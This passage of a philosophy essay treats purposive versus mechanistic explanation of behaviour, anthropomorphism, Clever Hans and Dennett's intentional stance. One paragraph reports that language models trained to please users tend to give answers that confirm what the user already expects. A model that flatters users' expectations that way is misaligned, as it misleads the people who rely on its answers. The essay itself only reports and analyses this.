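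In a later paper, *How is mechanism conceivable?* (published online in 2012), Taylor asks whether a neurophysiological account of human behaviour must be mechanist. If not, the physiology of the brain could be complete even if the completeness premise were false.

### Sufficient causes and necessary ones

Other critics grant completeness and attack the rest of the argument. Alvin Goldman, who replied to Malcolm almost immediately, accepted that a desire can normally cause a movement only if the movement would not have happened without it. But he denied that a sufficient neural cause makes the desire unnecessary. Call the neural state *N*, the desire *D* and the movement *M*. Then consider two statements:

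- *N* is sufficient for *M*: whenever *N* occurs, *M* occurs.
- *D* is necessary for *M*: *M* never occurs without *D*.

Both can be true, provided that *N* never occurs without *D*. Malcolm's argument depends on *N* still occurring when we imagine the man without the desire. But if the man had not wanted his hat, his brain would presumably have been in a different state, and he would have stayed on the ground. Adams and Dickinson's rats are a real example. The illness that made them want the pellets less, and so press less, must also have changed their brains.

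Another of Malcolm's examples shows where his argument goes wrong. A man turns a doorknob just as a hidden electric mechanism opens the door. Turning the knob has no effect on the mechanism, so the man does not open the door. Malcolm next supposes that a second device turns the knob, and then treats the man's nervous system as a third mechanism of the same type, which moves his hand. But the device in the door would have opened it even if the man had not touched the knob. The dispute is about whether his nervous system would likewise have moved his hand regardless of what he intended.

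Malcolm considered the suggestion that one neural state causes both the intention and the movement. He answered that if this were only a fact about nature, the state that makes people climb might always have come with an intention not to climb. Everyone might then always do the opposite of what they intended, which he thought absurd. Perhaps this is absurd only because we wouldn't call a state "the intention to climb" unless it usually led to climbing. A neural state could meet that condition.

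### Kim's objection to having two causes

Kim (1993), in *Mechanism, purpose, and explanatory exclusion*, reopened the dispute between Malcolm and Goldman. The abstract of the Spanish version, *Mecanismo, propósito y exclusión explicativa* (1990), states his principle: no event can have more than one complete and independent explanation. Kim thinks that Goldman's pairing of desire and neural state is unstable as it stands. Suppose the two always occur together by law, and each is sufficient to raise an arm. In a passage from the paper, Kim raises three difficulties:

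- The arm seems to have one cause too many, like a man killed by two bullets when either would have been enough. It would be very odd if everything anyone did had two sufficient causes. One could reply that, unlike the bullets, the desire and the neural state never occur apart. But the more tightly a law ties them together, the less they look like two independent explanations.
- If they can't occur apart, it is unclear why we should regard them as two sufficient causes, and not as two parts of one.
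- A desire can hardly act on the arm muscles directly, as if by telekinesis. It must work through the chain of physical causes that starts with the neural state, so its power to move the arm depends on that state.

Kim argues that the difficulties disappear once we say either that the desire is the neural state or that one depends on the other. He therefore allows that the same climb can have both a purposive and a mechanistic explanation, provided they are not both complete and independent. This conclusion is much weaker than Malcolm's. Kim's principle supports the exclusion premise, but his third difficulty is a reason to reject the independence premise.

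According to *Explanatory exclusion and mental explanation* (2016), Kim at first allowed for mental causes that depend on physical ones. He later denied that these were causes, because the physical cause is sufficient by itself, but he did not make the same change to his view of explanations. Campbell (2013), in *Reasons and the First-Person*, reads Kim's later work on action differently. In that work, Kim explains actions by the agent's reasons, and Campbell argues that this points towards accepting several types of explanation, though Kim denied it.

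If "he wanted his hat" and "his brain was in state *N*" describe the same event, it also isn't obvious whether someone who offers both has given one explanation or two. Gibb argues in *Explanatory Exclusion and Causal Exclusion* that Kim's principle depends on a second principle about how to tell explanations apart, and that both ways of defending that second principle are implausible. She still thinks that a far weaker version of Kim's principle leaves dualists, who hold that the mind is not physical, with a problem about how the mind explains anything.

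### Davidson's identity

Donald Davidson had already defended the first of Kim's two options in "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), where he argued that reasons are causes. Suppose the man on the ladder wants his hat and would also like to see over his neighbour's fence. Each desire is a reason to climb, but he may be climbing only because of the hat. Davidson thought we can't make sense of this "because" unless the first reason caused the climb and the second didn't.

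In "Mental Events" (1970) he argued that mental causes are physical events. His argument has three premises:

- Some mental events cause physical events, as when noticing that his hat is on the roof leads a man to climb.
- Where one event causes another, there is a strict law that covers them under some description.
- No strict law covers events described in mental terms. (The part of this thesis that denies strict laws between the mental and the physical is the "psychophysical anomalism" of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*.)

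So the noticing must also have a physical description that brings it under a strict law, which makes it a physical event. If Davidson is right, the independence premise is false, because the noticing is the neural cause of the climb and so can't compete with it.

Malcolm had rejected an earlier identity theory. He thought it meaningless to ask where in the brain an intention is, and hopeless to explain how having an intention could be the same property as being in a neural condition. The objection about properties does not apply to Davidson, who needs only a single event that has both properties.

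But if one event has two properties, we can ask which of them mattered. When a falling piano kills someone, its weight matters and its colour doesn't. Kim and other critics objected that if the strict laws involve only physical properties, being a desire might be as irrelevant to the climb as the piano's colour is to the death. So Davidson's identity defeats the exclusion argument as stated, but critics can restate it in terms of properties instead of events. Goldman's reply is still useful here, because the piano could have been a different colour and still killed someone, but it is hard to see how the climber's brain could have been the same in every relevant respect without his wanting the hat.

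### A model that doesn't compete

Hochstein (2012), in *Minds, models and mechanisms*, avoids the competition between mechanism and purpose by treating explanations that cite beliefs and desires as what he calls phenomenological models, not mechanistic ones. A mechanistic model identifies a system's parts, how they are arranged and how they affect one another. A phenomenological model describes and predicts what the whole system does without specifying what produces it. (The name has nothing to do with conscious experience.) For example, the best way to predict how water will flow through a pipe is to treat it as a continuous fluid, even though it consists of molecules.

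Hochstein thinks that explaining people by their beliefs and desires is modelling of this type. It explains in a limited way, by indicating how things would have gone under other conditions. For example, if Jane had not been angry with her host, she would have come to the party. It doesn't show why such regularities hold, or when they will break down. Paul Churchland had objected that belief-and-desire psychology can't explain sleep, memory or mental illness, and Stephen Stich had objected that it fails for people in very unfamiliar societies. Hochstein replies that phenomenological models in science often have such limits, and that scientists don't discard them for that reason.

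Hochstein responds to the exclusion argument by denying that a purposive explanation is the kind of rival the exclusion premise forbids. This is a major concession, since he no longer holds that beliefs and desires are states inside people that cause what they do. A defender of the exclusion claim could agree that talk of purposes predicts behaviour and that only mechanisms produce it. Hochstein's proposal is therefore a better answer to the dispensability claim than to the exclusion claim.

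One of his own examples also fits the proposal badly. He reports that the neuroscience of vision stagnated in the 1960s and 1970s until researchers began to treat certain neurons as carrying information about the edges of objects. But this attributes something to particular parts of a mechanism, which a phenomenological model is not supposed to do. Samuli Pöyhönen accounts for such cases better. He argues that intentional terms can work within mechanistic explanations as tools for analysing the functions that produce the behaviour, although they sometimes add nothing.

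### Three danger signals and three escapes

Jonathan Bennett, who argued that neither belief nor desire alone can explain behaviour, accepts that each of an animal's actions, taken separately, has a mechanistic explanation, which is usually better than a purposive one. But he thinks a purposive explanation may still group the animal's actions in a way that no mechanistic explanation does.

Bennett (1983) argues in *Cognitive ethology* that a purposive generalisation is justified if it covers a class of events that no single mechanistic generalisation covers. If a single mechanistic generalisation covers the same class, Bennett prefers it because it is more basic and its concepts apply more widely. The table compares three imaginary versions of Bennett's example, an animal that escapes from leopards.

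| What the animal does | Mechanistic generalisations needed | Is the purposive one justified? |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs a tree whenever it smells a leopard | 1 | No |
| Climbs at the smell, hides in a crevice at the sight of spots, swims off at an alarm call | 3 | Doubtful |
| After any of these signals, climbs, hides or swims, depending on which will work | 9 | Yes |

Saying that the first animal "does what will get it away from leopards" adds nothing to "when it smells this smell, it climbs". The second animal is a borderline case, since Bennett allows that a mechanical explanation may be the better one even if it takes two or three generalisations. The third animal combines three signals with three escapes, so a list of what it does needs nine entries, such as "if it hears the call and only the stream is open, it swims". The purposive generalisation covers all nine: when the animal has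 evidence of a leopard, it does something that will get it away.

The purposive generalisation also covers cases that are not on the list. If the animal comes across fresh leopard tracks, which the list doesn't include, we would expect it to escape by whichever route is open. But Bennett notes in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* that a pattern doesn't support predictions if it is a coincidence. He imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. They happen to be all the cities he knows that have a ward system, but that gives us no reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. So the prediction about the animal is justified only if there is a reason why all its responses lead away from leopards. Evolution would be one if it preserved the responses because they had this effect. Learning would be another if the animal drops responses that fail and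 adds ones that work.

Bennett's nine generalisations connect signals directly to movements, and a physiologist could simplify them by looking inside the animal. Suppose each signal puts the animal into the same state of alarm, and the alarm, together with the open route, produces the movement. That takes six links instead of nine, three into the state and three out of it. With ten signals and ten escapes, it would take 20 links instead of 100. The purposive generalisation is still simpler, but the difference is smaller than in the table. But the alarm state also plays part of the role we would expect of a belief that a leopard is near, so finding the mechanism in an animal like this could support the purposive explanation rather than displace it.

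Davidson took Bennett to imply that an animal could lose its beliefs when scientists discovered a single mechanism behind its behaviour. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* answers that it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows of it. Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still have beliefs about them. Bennett agrees that it could if many different clues set off the one movement, but not if a single kind of stimulus always does.

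Bennett's condition fits the revaluation tests less well. A rat that presses one lever for one kind of pellet varies little in what it responds to or how, yet Adams and Dickinson's rats gave good evidence of acting on a goal. For simplicity, Bennett leaves aside changes in an animal's state that switch responses on and off, but revaluation tests measure such changes. So an animal that fails his condition may still have a goal.

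### A thermostat and a vending machine

A thermostat fails the condition, although it counts as purposeful by the feedback definition. Its switch closes when its temperature falls to 66 degrees Fahrenheit and opens when it rises to 70. This explains all the behaviour covered by the purposive account, which is that the thermostat does what it can to keep a room near 68 degrees. Bennett concludes that the purposive account is false. The condition seems to support only the weaker conclusion that the account is unnecessary, since a description can be true even if a simpler one covers the same cases.

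Bennett still prefers the thermostat as an illustration to the philosopher Ned Block's two-state vending machine. In its first state, the machine gives a Coke for a dime (ten cents), but a nickel (five cents) only moves it into the second state, where another nickel gets the Coke. Block called the second state a low-level analogue of a desire for a nickel. Bennett objects that a desire should lead a system to do what it "thinks" will get it what it wants, and this machine does nothing to obtain a nickel. The thermostat at least has something like a goal and does something that brings it about. Bennett grants that the vending machine resembles a mind in one respect. The first nickel produces no Coke but changes how the machine will respond to the next, much as an animal may take something in now and act on it later.

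### If the argument works, it works on people

The exclusion argument applies to people as well as to snails and machines. If completeness holds for human bodies and the other premises are true, no one has ever climbed a ladder to fetch a hat. Malcolm saw this and looked for exceptions. A driver who brakes suddenly may not have intended to brake before doing so. The intention is then part of what makes the braking an action, not a cause of it, so a complete neurophysiology might not rule it out. But most of what people do has parts that they do for the sake of the whole, as when a painter dips the brush in order to paint the wall. If nobody did anything for a purpose, there would be no intentional activities. Malcolm thought it very plausible, though he could not prove it, that there would then be no intentional actions at all.

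Malcolm argues that if mechanism rules out intentions, nobody can assert that mechanism is true, because asserting is an intentional action and so would be a counterexample. People also couldn't have reasons of their own for accepting mechanism. A mechanist could avoid these paradoxes only by making an exception of himself. Malcolm admits that this does not show mechanism is false, since the universe might have contained only mechanisms, with nobody to assert anything.

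People do make assertions, so if completeness is true, the natural conclusion is that one of the exclusion argument's other premises is false. We have much better evidence that people say and do things on purpose than that their purposes explain nothing when there is a sufficient neural cause.

In a postscript, Malcolm admits that he doesn't believe he has really proved the two explanations incompatible. He adds that speech stops seeming like speech when he thinks of its neural causes, especially if he imagines a technician controlling them. He wonders whether a misleading analogy is to blame, and it probably is. He had earlier imagined a technician who makes a boy run after a ball by altering the states of his nervous system. That boy would run whether or not he wanted the ball, whereas a boy whose own interest in the ball affects his nervous system would stop running if he lost interest.

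*Malcolm's Argument*, a set of teaching notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, extends the argument to machines. On this argument, no machine acts autonomously because everything it does has a mechanistic explanation. But if human movements also have complete mechanistic explanations, the same reasoning means that no person acts autonomously either. Denying purposes only to machines on these grounds would require showing that some human movements lack a sufficient physical cause. Otherwise, the difference must lie in what the mechanisms do, such as whether they can combine many signals with many responses, or change a response when its result loses its value.

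## Projection and what it proves

Many people distrust talk of purposes because humans see purposes almost everywhere, including in things that have none, which is a simpler reason than the exclusion argument.

In *The Natural History of Religion* (1757), the Scottish philosopher David Hume described a universal tendency to think of all beings as like ourselves. People find faces in the moon and armies in the clouds, and they credit whatever hurts or pleases them with malice or goodwill. Even philosophers had attributed a horror of the vacuum to lifeless matter. In Hume's view, people fall back on such ideas because they can't see the real causes of what happens to them, the structure and regular working of the minute parts of things. He thought gamblers and sailors were therefore especially superstitious, since their lives depend heavily on accident. People who quote Hume tend to leave out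 his condition that we ascribe malice and goodwill in this way "if not corrected by experience and reflection".

### A film about two triangles and a disc

Heider and Simmel's *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944) showed that a few moving shapes are enough to trigger the tendency to project. In their film, which lasts about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle, part of which opens and closes like a door. Heider and Simmel made the film by photographing cardboard shapes and moving them slightly between exposures. They showed it twice to 34 undergraduate women and asked them only to write down what happened.

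Thirty-three of the women described the shapes in the film as living beings, mostly people, though two saw birds. Nineteen told a connected story. In a typical one, a man has planned to meet a girl, she arrives with another man, the men fight, and the girl goes into a room to get out of the way. The remaining woman described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, but once called the large triangle "he".

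The experimenters told the 36 viewers in a second group to treat the shapes as people, so their answers don't show how readily viewers do this unprompted, but they do show how closely viewers agree. Thirty-five described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and 33 thought the disc had entered the house out of fear or for protection.

Viewers were also responding to features of the movement itself. In one scene the large triangle lunges at the disc, which darts to another corner before they touch. Of the 36 viewers, 33 wrote that the disc was running away, frightened or otherwise keeping its distance. A third group, of 44, saw the film backwards, so that the disc moved first. Only four of them interpreted this scene, and three of the four thought the disc was driving the triangle out, trying to catch it or keeping it in. So a viewer who says the disc is fleeing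 has correctly noticed the order in which the shapes move, but has also attributed to the disc a fear it doesn't have.

We can't learn from the experiment how often people mistakenly see purposes in ordinary life. Heider and Simmel deliberately did not consider whether the answers were correct, and they had arranged the shapes to move much as people might. Even they, who had cut the triangles out of cardboard, summarised the action with words such as "fight" and "chases", because a purely geometrical description would have been too complicated to follow.

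### What makes the habit stronger

People don't anthropomorphise everything equally. Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in *On seeing human* (2007) that the amount depends on three factors:

- Elicited agent knowledge: people reason from what they know about human beings when that knowledge comes readily to mind and seems to apply.
- Effectance motivation: they want to understand what the thing is doing, so that they can deal with it successfully.
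- Sociality motivation: they want company, and anthropomorphise more when they lack it.

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies of effectance motivation. When the researchers increased this motivation, for example by making a non-human agent seem less predictable, people anthropomorphised more. This fits what Hume wrote about gamblers and sailors.

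Some of these influences mislead people more than others. *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* lists a human-like shape, voice and gestures among the features that lead people to anthropomorphise robots. A chimpanzee's face resembles ours because of shared ancestry, and the resemblance may extend to its brain, but a designer can put a human-like face on a machine with almost anything inside. Loneliness is an even worse guide, because it is a fact only about the observer.

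Fluent language is particularly likely to prompt projection. In the 1960s people credited ELIZA, a simple chatbot that imitated a psychotherapist, with an understanding it did not have, which researchers still call the ELIZA effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) proposes the name "linguistic pareidolia" for a similar effect with current systems, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds. Coherent, responsive or emotional text gives the impression of a mind behind it, and that impression may persist even when readers know a computer wrote the text.

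The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that the impression of talking to an agent soon fades with ELIZA but persists with a large language model, and they consider this difference important. Freire and colleagues answer that better performance may just make the ELIZA effect stronger. That is possible, but a system that really had more of the relevant capacities would also keep up the impression for longer, so the persistence of the impression doesn't favour either side. Freire and colleagues propose the term in a review, without an experiment to test it, and they stress that some psychological attributions to artificial systems may be correct.

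### From a human habit to a missing purpose

Critics of purpose-talk often go straight from evidence of this kind to a conclusion about the animal or machine. Written out, their debunking argument has three steps:

1. People ascribe purposes to things whether or not the things have them.
2. So the fact that people ascribe a purpose to something is no evidence that it has one.
3. So it probably has none.

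The second step follows only if people ascribe purposes equally often to things that have them and things that don't. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that people often ascribe purposes to things that have none. A detector that gives many false alarms can still provide evidence. Freire and colleagues describe the psychologist Justin Barrett's theory that people detect too many agents because mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is far less harmful than overlooking a real one.

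Suppose a walker hears 1,000 rustles in the bushes, and predators cause 10 of them while the wind causes the rest. The walker takes fright at all 10 caused by predators and at a fifth of the other 990, which is 198. Only 10 of the 208 frights, or about 5%, are justified. But predators cause only 1% of all the rustles, so the walker's fright, though usually mistaken, raises the probability of a predator nearly fivefold.

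The third step fails even if we grant the second. When a car's fuel gauge is stuck at "full", its reading is no evidence that the tank has petrol in it or that it is empty. The driver has to rely on whatever else she knows, such as how far she has driven since she last filled up.

A critic could repair the argument by adding that purposes are rare. If hardly anything of a certain kind has a purpose, then a thing of that kind probably has none unless there is evidence that it does. This is a sound way to reason about stones. Varella (2018), in *The Biology and Evolution of the Three Psychological Tendencies to Anthropomorphize*, describes the "sailing" stones of Death Valley in California, which leave long, nearly straight tracks across the ground, as if each had chosen the shortest route. Melting sheets of thin ice and light winds move them. Before anyone discovered this, what we know about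 stones already gave us good reason to doubt that they were moving on purpose, and the discovery settled the matter. The human habit of seeing purposes explains only why the tracks look purposeful.

The added premise is much less plausible for rats, and some of the evidence about them doesn't depend on anyone's first impression. For example, rats press a lever less after the pellets lose their value. The same goes for people. Someone who sees jealousy in a triangle presumably interprets their neighbours in the same way, and is often right about them.

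So the debunking argument supports the origin claim well but adds no support to the falsity claim. Its practical use is to discount people's certainty as evidence. If a snail's owner is certain that the snail is timid, or a user is certain that a chatbot means well, that certainty should count for very little, because we would expect people to feel it in many cases where they were wrong.

### Morgan's canon

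Morgan's canon, as psychologists call it, is a rule for deciding what to believe about an animal. Morgan wrote in 1894 that nobody may interpret an action as "the outcome of the exercise of a higher psychical faculty" if they can interpret it as the outcome of one that "stands lower in the psychological scale".

The canon is a rule for preferring a simpler mind to a cleverer one, though people often cite it as a reason to prefer a mechanism to a mind. As Wynne points out, Morgan didn't want to do without minds. He thought we have to judge animals by the human mind, since it is the only one we know at first hand, and he wanted everyone in the field to train in introspection. In a later edition he added that the canon doesn't rule out a higher faculty if there is independent evidence that the animal has it.

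Morgan's own dog, Tony, would lift the latch of a gate with the back of his head and let himself out. Morgan held that Tony had hit on the movement by accident and kept it because it had led to his escape, though a visitor might have supposed that he understood latches. Morgan tried repeatedly to teach Tony to lift the latch with his muzzle, offering biscuits as a reward, but never succeeded. Tony kept using the back of his head for the rest of his life, some five or six years. The failed training is better evidence for Morgan's explanation than his canon is, because the biscuits gave Tony a reason to change his method, and a dog that understood the latch should have been able to.

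The most famous warning against ignoring the canon is the case of Clever Hans, a horse that drew crowds in Berlin at the start of the twentieth century. He seemed to add, subtract and tell the time, tapping out his answers with a hoof. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, his owner sincerely believed Hans could do these things, but an investigation found that he got the right answer only by reading the questioner's face and body.

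John Kennedy, a British student of insect behaviour, drew a much broader conclusion in *The New Anthropomorphism* (1992). According to *Beyond Anthropomorphism*, he thought people wrongly attribute properties such as feeling, purpose, intentionality, consciousness and even cognition to animals. Kennedy thought natural selection had probably built the habit into us, perhaps because it helped our ancestors to predict and control animals. This is awkward for his criticism, because if ascribing purposes to animals really helped people to predict them, the ascriptions must have corresponded to something in the animals' behaviour, even if it wasn't a purpose. *Beyond Anthropomorphism* objects to ruling out such attributions in advance instead of investigating them, and notes that the critics disagree among themselves about which ones are anthropomorphic.

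Wynne would also drop mental terms altogether. He argues that these terms refer to causes outside the physical world, and that mental states are private, so nobody can study them objectively. Neither objection applies when an experimenter defines a mental state by its effects, as Heyes and Dickinson do for a rat's belief about what a lever does.

He is more persuasive when he offers a rival explanation. If conditioning makes dogs crouch over broken objects, its usual effects should appear, including one he mentions called blocking. An animal that already has a reliable signal for an event learns little about a second signal that accompanies it. Suppose a dog has learnt that broken crockery means a scolding, and its owner then scolds it several times over broken crockery and a chewed slipper together. If conditioning is the explanation, the slipper alone should hardly make the dog crouch,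 even if the dog chewed it, whereas a remorseful dog should crouch at the slipper too.

### Whether the simpler mind is likelier

The American philosopher Elliott Sober asked why anyone should expect the simpler mind to be the real one. One possible answer is that simpler explanations are better in general, but it isn't obvious which kind of simplicity should count. Suppose that people and chimpanzees behave alike, and that people do so by working out what somebody else knows. If chimpanzees do the same, evolution may have produced the ability only once, in a common ancestor. If chimpanzees rely on associations instead, their minds are simpler but the evolutionary history is more complicated, because evolution must have produced two ways of arriving at the same behaviour.

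Sober and the primatologist Frans de Waal have discussed this argument. It is strongest for close relatives that inherited the behaviour from the same ancestor, and it does not support attributing fear to snails just because both snails and people flinch.

De Waal mainly objects that the canon guards against only one kind of mistake. He coined the word "anthropodenial" for another kind, "a blindness to the humanlike characteristics of other animals". For example, the social grunts of vervet monkeys sound much the same to people, and researchers used to think they carried no meaning. In 1982 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth reported that the monkeys recognise four different signals in them. Asterisk describes gibbons that ignored useful tools experimenters had laid on the ground. Gibbons live in trees, and their hands are bad at picking things up from a flat surface. When the experimenters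 hung the tools from a branch, the gibbons readily used them.

These are real mistakes, and the canon would not have prevented them. But a list of successes can also mislead. According to the same essay, researchers tend to choose animals they already think are clever, and journals reward surprising abilities, so we hear less about the animals that turn out to be doing something simple.

Cameron Buckner, another American philosopher, thinks researchers often go wrong by measuring animals against an exaggerated picture of human thought, a mistake he calls "anthropofabulation". They may deny that an ape understands what others can see, on the grounds that it only responds to cues such as where their eyes are pointing. Yet people depend on such cues too, and nobody concludes that people don't understand one another. Buckner thinks we should compare the ape with what people actually do when they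 face the same problem, which can be very different from what they think they do. Clever Hans's questioners, for example, didn't know that their own movements were giving the answer away.

Dacey makes a more general objection in *Anthropomorphism as Cognitive Bias*. He agrees that people unconsciously interpret animals as they interpret each other and that this often misleads them. But the resulting errors share only their source, and overestimating intelligence is just one of them. The mistake about the vervets' grunts came from relying on human ears, and it made the monkeys seem simpler than they are. If the errors go in both directions, a rule that always adjusts in the same direction can't correct them, and we have to test each case.

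### Putting the horse's arithmetic at risk

To improve on a projection, the observer has to derive a prediction from it that could fail and that a named rival mechanism doesn't also make.

Bruni, Perconti and Plebe (2018), in *Anti-anthropomorphism and Its Limits*, are more lenient. They would let researchers who know an animal's biology use empathy to predict its behavior, and would call the anthropomorphism fruitful if the prediction came true. Predictions about Clever Hans met that standard almost daily. People who believed he could add expected him to tap five times for two plus three, and he did.

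Sceptics at first suspected that Hans's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, was secretly signalling to him. This explanation was specific enough to test, and people did so by having others question Hans while von Osten was away. Hans still answered correctly. A commission that examined him in September 1904 found no sign of trickery. The canon would have been little use at this point, because the only lower explanation anybody had worked out had just failed.

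The psychologist Oskar Pfungst then considered whether questioners were signalling without knowing it. To test this, he needed questions whose answers nobody present knew. In one test, von Osten whispered a number in the horse's ear, Pfungst whispered another, and they asked Hans for the sum. Each man knew only his own number. In other tests, Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinkers so that he couldn't see the questioner. The table shows what each of the three explanations predicts and, in the last column, what Hans usually did.

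| Test | Hans does the sum | Von Osten signals on purpose | Any questioner signals unawares | Hans's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von Osten asks, in full view | Right | Right | Right | Right |
| Somebody else asks, with von Osten away | Right | Wrong | Right | Right |
| Nobody present knows the answer | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| The questioner knows it, but Hans can't see him | Right | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

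All three explanations predict the result in the first row, so years of such performances had been no evidence for arithmetic over its rivals. The second row shows why careful people came to believe in Hans. They had fairly tested arithmetic against deliberate signalling, and it had passed. It failed only when Pfungst compared it with the third explanation, which nobody had tested before.

Pfungst also identified the signal. People leaned forward slightly to watch the hoof when Hans began to tap, and raised their heads a little when he reached the right number. Pfungst could start and stop the horse by making these movements deliberately. This matters because wrong answers alone might have had another cause, such as the horse being too upset by unfamiliar blinkers to add.

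From then on, the belief that Hans could do arithmetic was a hypothesis with a definite test. It was false, but it would be misleading to call it a projection, which is a different criticism. A projection can also be true. A child who says that the dog wants its dinner, just as she says that the moon wants to follow her home, is projecting in both cases but is probably right about the dog.

The same kind of mistake is easy to make with a language model, as it was in research on teaching language to apes. Asterisk notes that developers train these models to please their users, and that the models are good at picking up what a user has in mind. Users may therefore get answers that seem to confirm what they expected, whether that was a conscious machine or a simple one. Pfungst's precaution would help here if the person writing the questions didn't know which answers would support the hypothesis,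 but the wording of a question could still suggest an answer.

Pfungst's experiments did not test whether Hans wanted his reward and knew he had to see the questioner to earn it. That is a natural explanation of why he strained to see the questioner when he wore blinkers, but he may instead have looked out of habit, because looking at the questioner had so often come before bread or carrots. One could distinguish these explanations by letting Hans eat carrots elsewhere until he no longer cared for them, and then questioning him again without a reward. If he was looking in order to get carrots, he should make less effort to see the questioner than he would for a food he still liked.

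## The intentional stance and the argument from prediction

People who believed that Clever Hans could add predicted his taps correctly for years. They were wrong about the horse, but their predictions succeeded because the movements of the questioner's head made his taps match the answers. Defenders of intentional vocabulary often start from such successes. If supposing that a system has beliefs and desires repeatedly leads to good predictions, even in new situations, the supposition must correspond to something. It is harder to say what that is, and whether it should be called a belief.

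### An Amoeba as large as a whale

Jennings gave an early form of the argument in *Behavior of the Lower Organisms* (1906). After long study of Amoeba, he was convinced that if it were big enough to be part of everyday life, people would attribute hunger and desire to it on the same grounds as they do to a dog. If it were as large as a whale, he suggested, attributing these states to it might save someone from being eaten. He thought doing so already helped investigators predict what Amoeba would do under the microscope.

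Jennings did not think this showed that Amoeba was conscious, nor did he think wants were needed to explain such behaviour. He describes a green species of Paramecium that contains chlorophyll and so produces oxygen in the light. While the water holds plenty of oxygen, the cell swims into the dark. When the oxygen has nearly run out, it turns back at the edge of the dark. A colourless species, which gets no oxygen from light, doesn't turn back. Someone who supposed that the green cell wanted oxygen and knew where to get it would predict all this correctly. But Jennings saw no reason to credit the cell with that knowledge. In his view, darkness cuts off the cell's oxygen, the shortage disturbs its chemistry, and the disturbance makes it change course. So ascribing the want helps anyone who doesn't know the chemistry to predict what the cell will do, but this doesn't show that the cell has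 the want.

Forty years later, Hebb reported in *Emotion In Man And Animal* that staff at the Yerkes Laboratories had spent two years recording the behaviour of adult chimpanzees without such anthropomorphic terms, hoping to give an objective account of how the animals differed. They recorded an almost endless series of acts and could find no order in it. Yet a quick, frankly anthropomorphic description of each animal's emotions and attitudes enabled a newcomer to handle the chimpanzees more safely.

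These words summarised how an animal behaved over years. The staff said that a chimpanzee called Bimba was friendly but quick-tempered and that another, Pati, hated people, although nobody could reliably tell their attacks apart. The difference lay in what they did the rest of the time, since Bimba encouraged people to pet her and Pati seldom made friendly approaches. The staff also remembered Bimba's attacks as open and provoked, and Pati's as stealthy. When they kept records, they found that Bimba attacked without cause more often than Pati, and fairly often lured her victim within reach by seeming friendly. (Being friendlier, she also had more chances.)

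Hebb gives no count of injuries or correct predictions for the two kinds of description, and a better way of recording might have revealed more order. Still, his report is reasonable evidence that "friendly" gave the keepers information they couldn't get from a list of acts. The mistake about Bimba shows that such words can also distort what people remember. Hebb took an emotion to be a state of the nervous system, inferred from behaviour, that makes some actions more likely. He thought naming it could be useful even if the conscious experience the name suggests did not exist.

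### Three ways to predict a chess program

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) turned these observations into a theory. He distinguished three strategies for predicting what something will do, and a chess program can illustrate all three.

From the physical stance, one would find out the state of every circuit in the computer and use the laws of physics to calculate what happens next. This should always work in principle, but nobody could do it during a game. From the design stance, one ignores what the computer is made of and assumes that it will work as designed. A programmer can read the code and work out the next move, provided that no component fails. The code may be too long for that, or unavailable. An ordinary opponent therefore adopts the intentional stance, which has four steps:

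1. Decide to treat the program as a rational agent.
2. Work out what it ought to believe, given its situation. It registers the whole board, so it should know where the pieces are and what each can capture.
3. Work out what it ought to want, given its purpose. It should want to win, and so to keep its rook.
4. Predict that it will do what serves those wants if the beliefs are true.

Suppose a chess program could take your knight but would lose its rook a few moves later if it did. You predict that it won't take the knight. This method rarely singles out one move, but Dennett estimates that it can usually rule out nine tenths of the legal ones.

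In the second step, one ascribes to the system all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a trusted friend's mistake. One also begins by assuming perfect rationality and lowers the estimate as necessary. For instance, a program that looks only two moves ahead will not foresee losing its rook in three, so one can predict that it will take the knight. One must make this adjustment before the prediction, because anyone who can decide afterwards what the program overlooked can make the intentional stance fit every move.

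Dennett holds that any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in abundance is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". People are free to adopt the stance or not, but whether it works is an objective matter, so a system doesn't become a believer just because someone describes it as one. Astrology is also a popular way to predict what people will do, and Dennett rejects it because its predictions fail.

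### When a pattern is real

Good predictions require some order in what one is predicting. Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asks when such an order is really there and when it only seems to be. His main example is a rectangle of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so the whole looks like five black bars. He then changes the colour of some dots at random.

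One can always describe such a picture by listing the colour of every dot, which takes 900 bits (yes-or-no answers). For Dennett, the data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than this list, even if no one has noticed the pattern. A description may state the rule for the bars and then add the exceptions.

How much error can a pattern survive? Suppose that it takes 50 bits to state the rule. Identifying a single dot among 900 takes 10 bits, because ten yes-or-no answers distinguish 1,024 possibilities. But numbering every exception is wasteful when there are many. If a proportion *p* of the dots are wrong, at random, the best code for the exceptions needs on average about

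900 × [−*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)] bits.

| Wrong dots | Full list | Rule plus numbered exceptions | Rule plus best code for exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (1%) | 900 | 140 | 123 |
| 90 (10%) | 900 | 950 | 472 |
| 225 (25%) | 900 | 2,300 | 780 |
| 450 (50%) | 900 | 4,550 | 950 |

The bars still pass the test when a quarter of the dots are wrong, but only with an efficient code. When half are wrong, no code helps, because knowing the rule no longer gives any information about a dot's colour.

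We often don't need to know the exceptions. Someone who bets on each dot using only the rule will be right three times out of four in the third picture, which is enough to make a lot of money. Dennett thinks belief and desire give us a pattern of this kind. They let us predict what people do without tracking every nerve cell, and in exchange we accept some errors.

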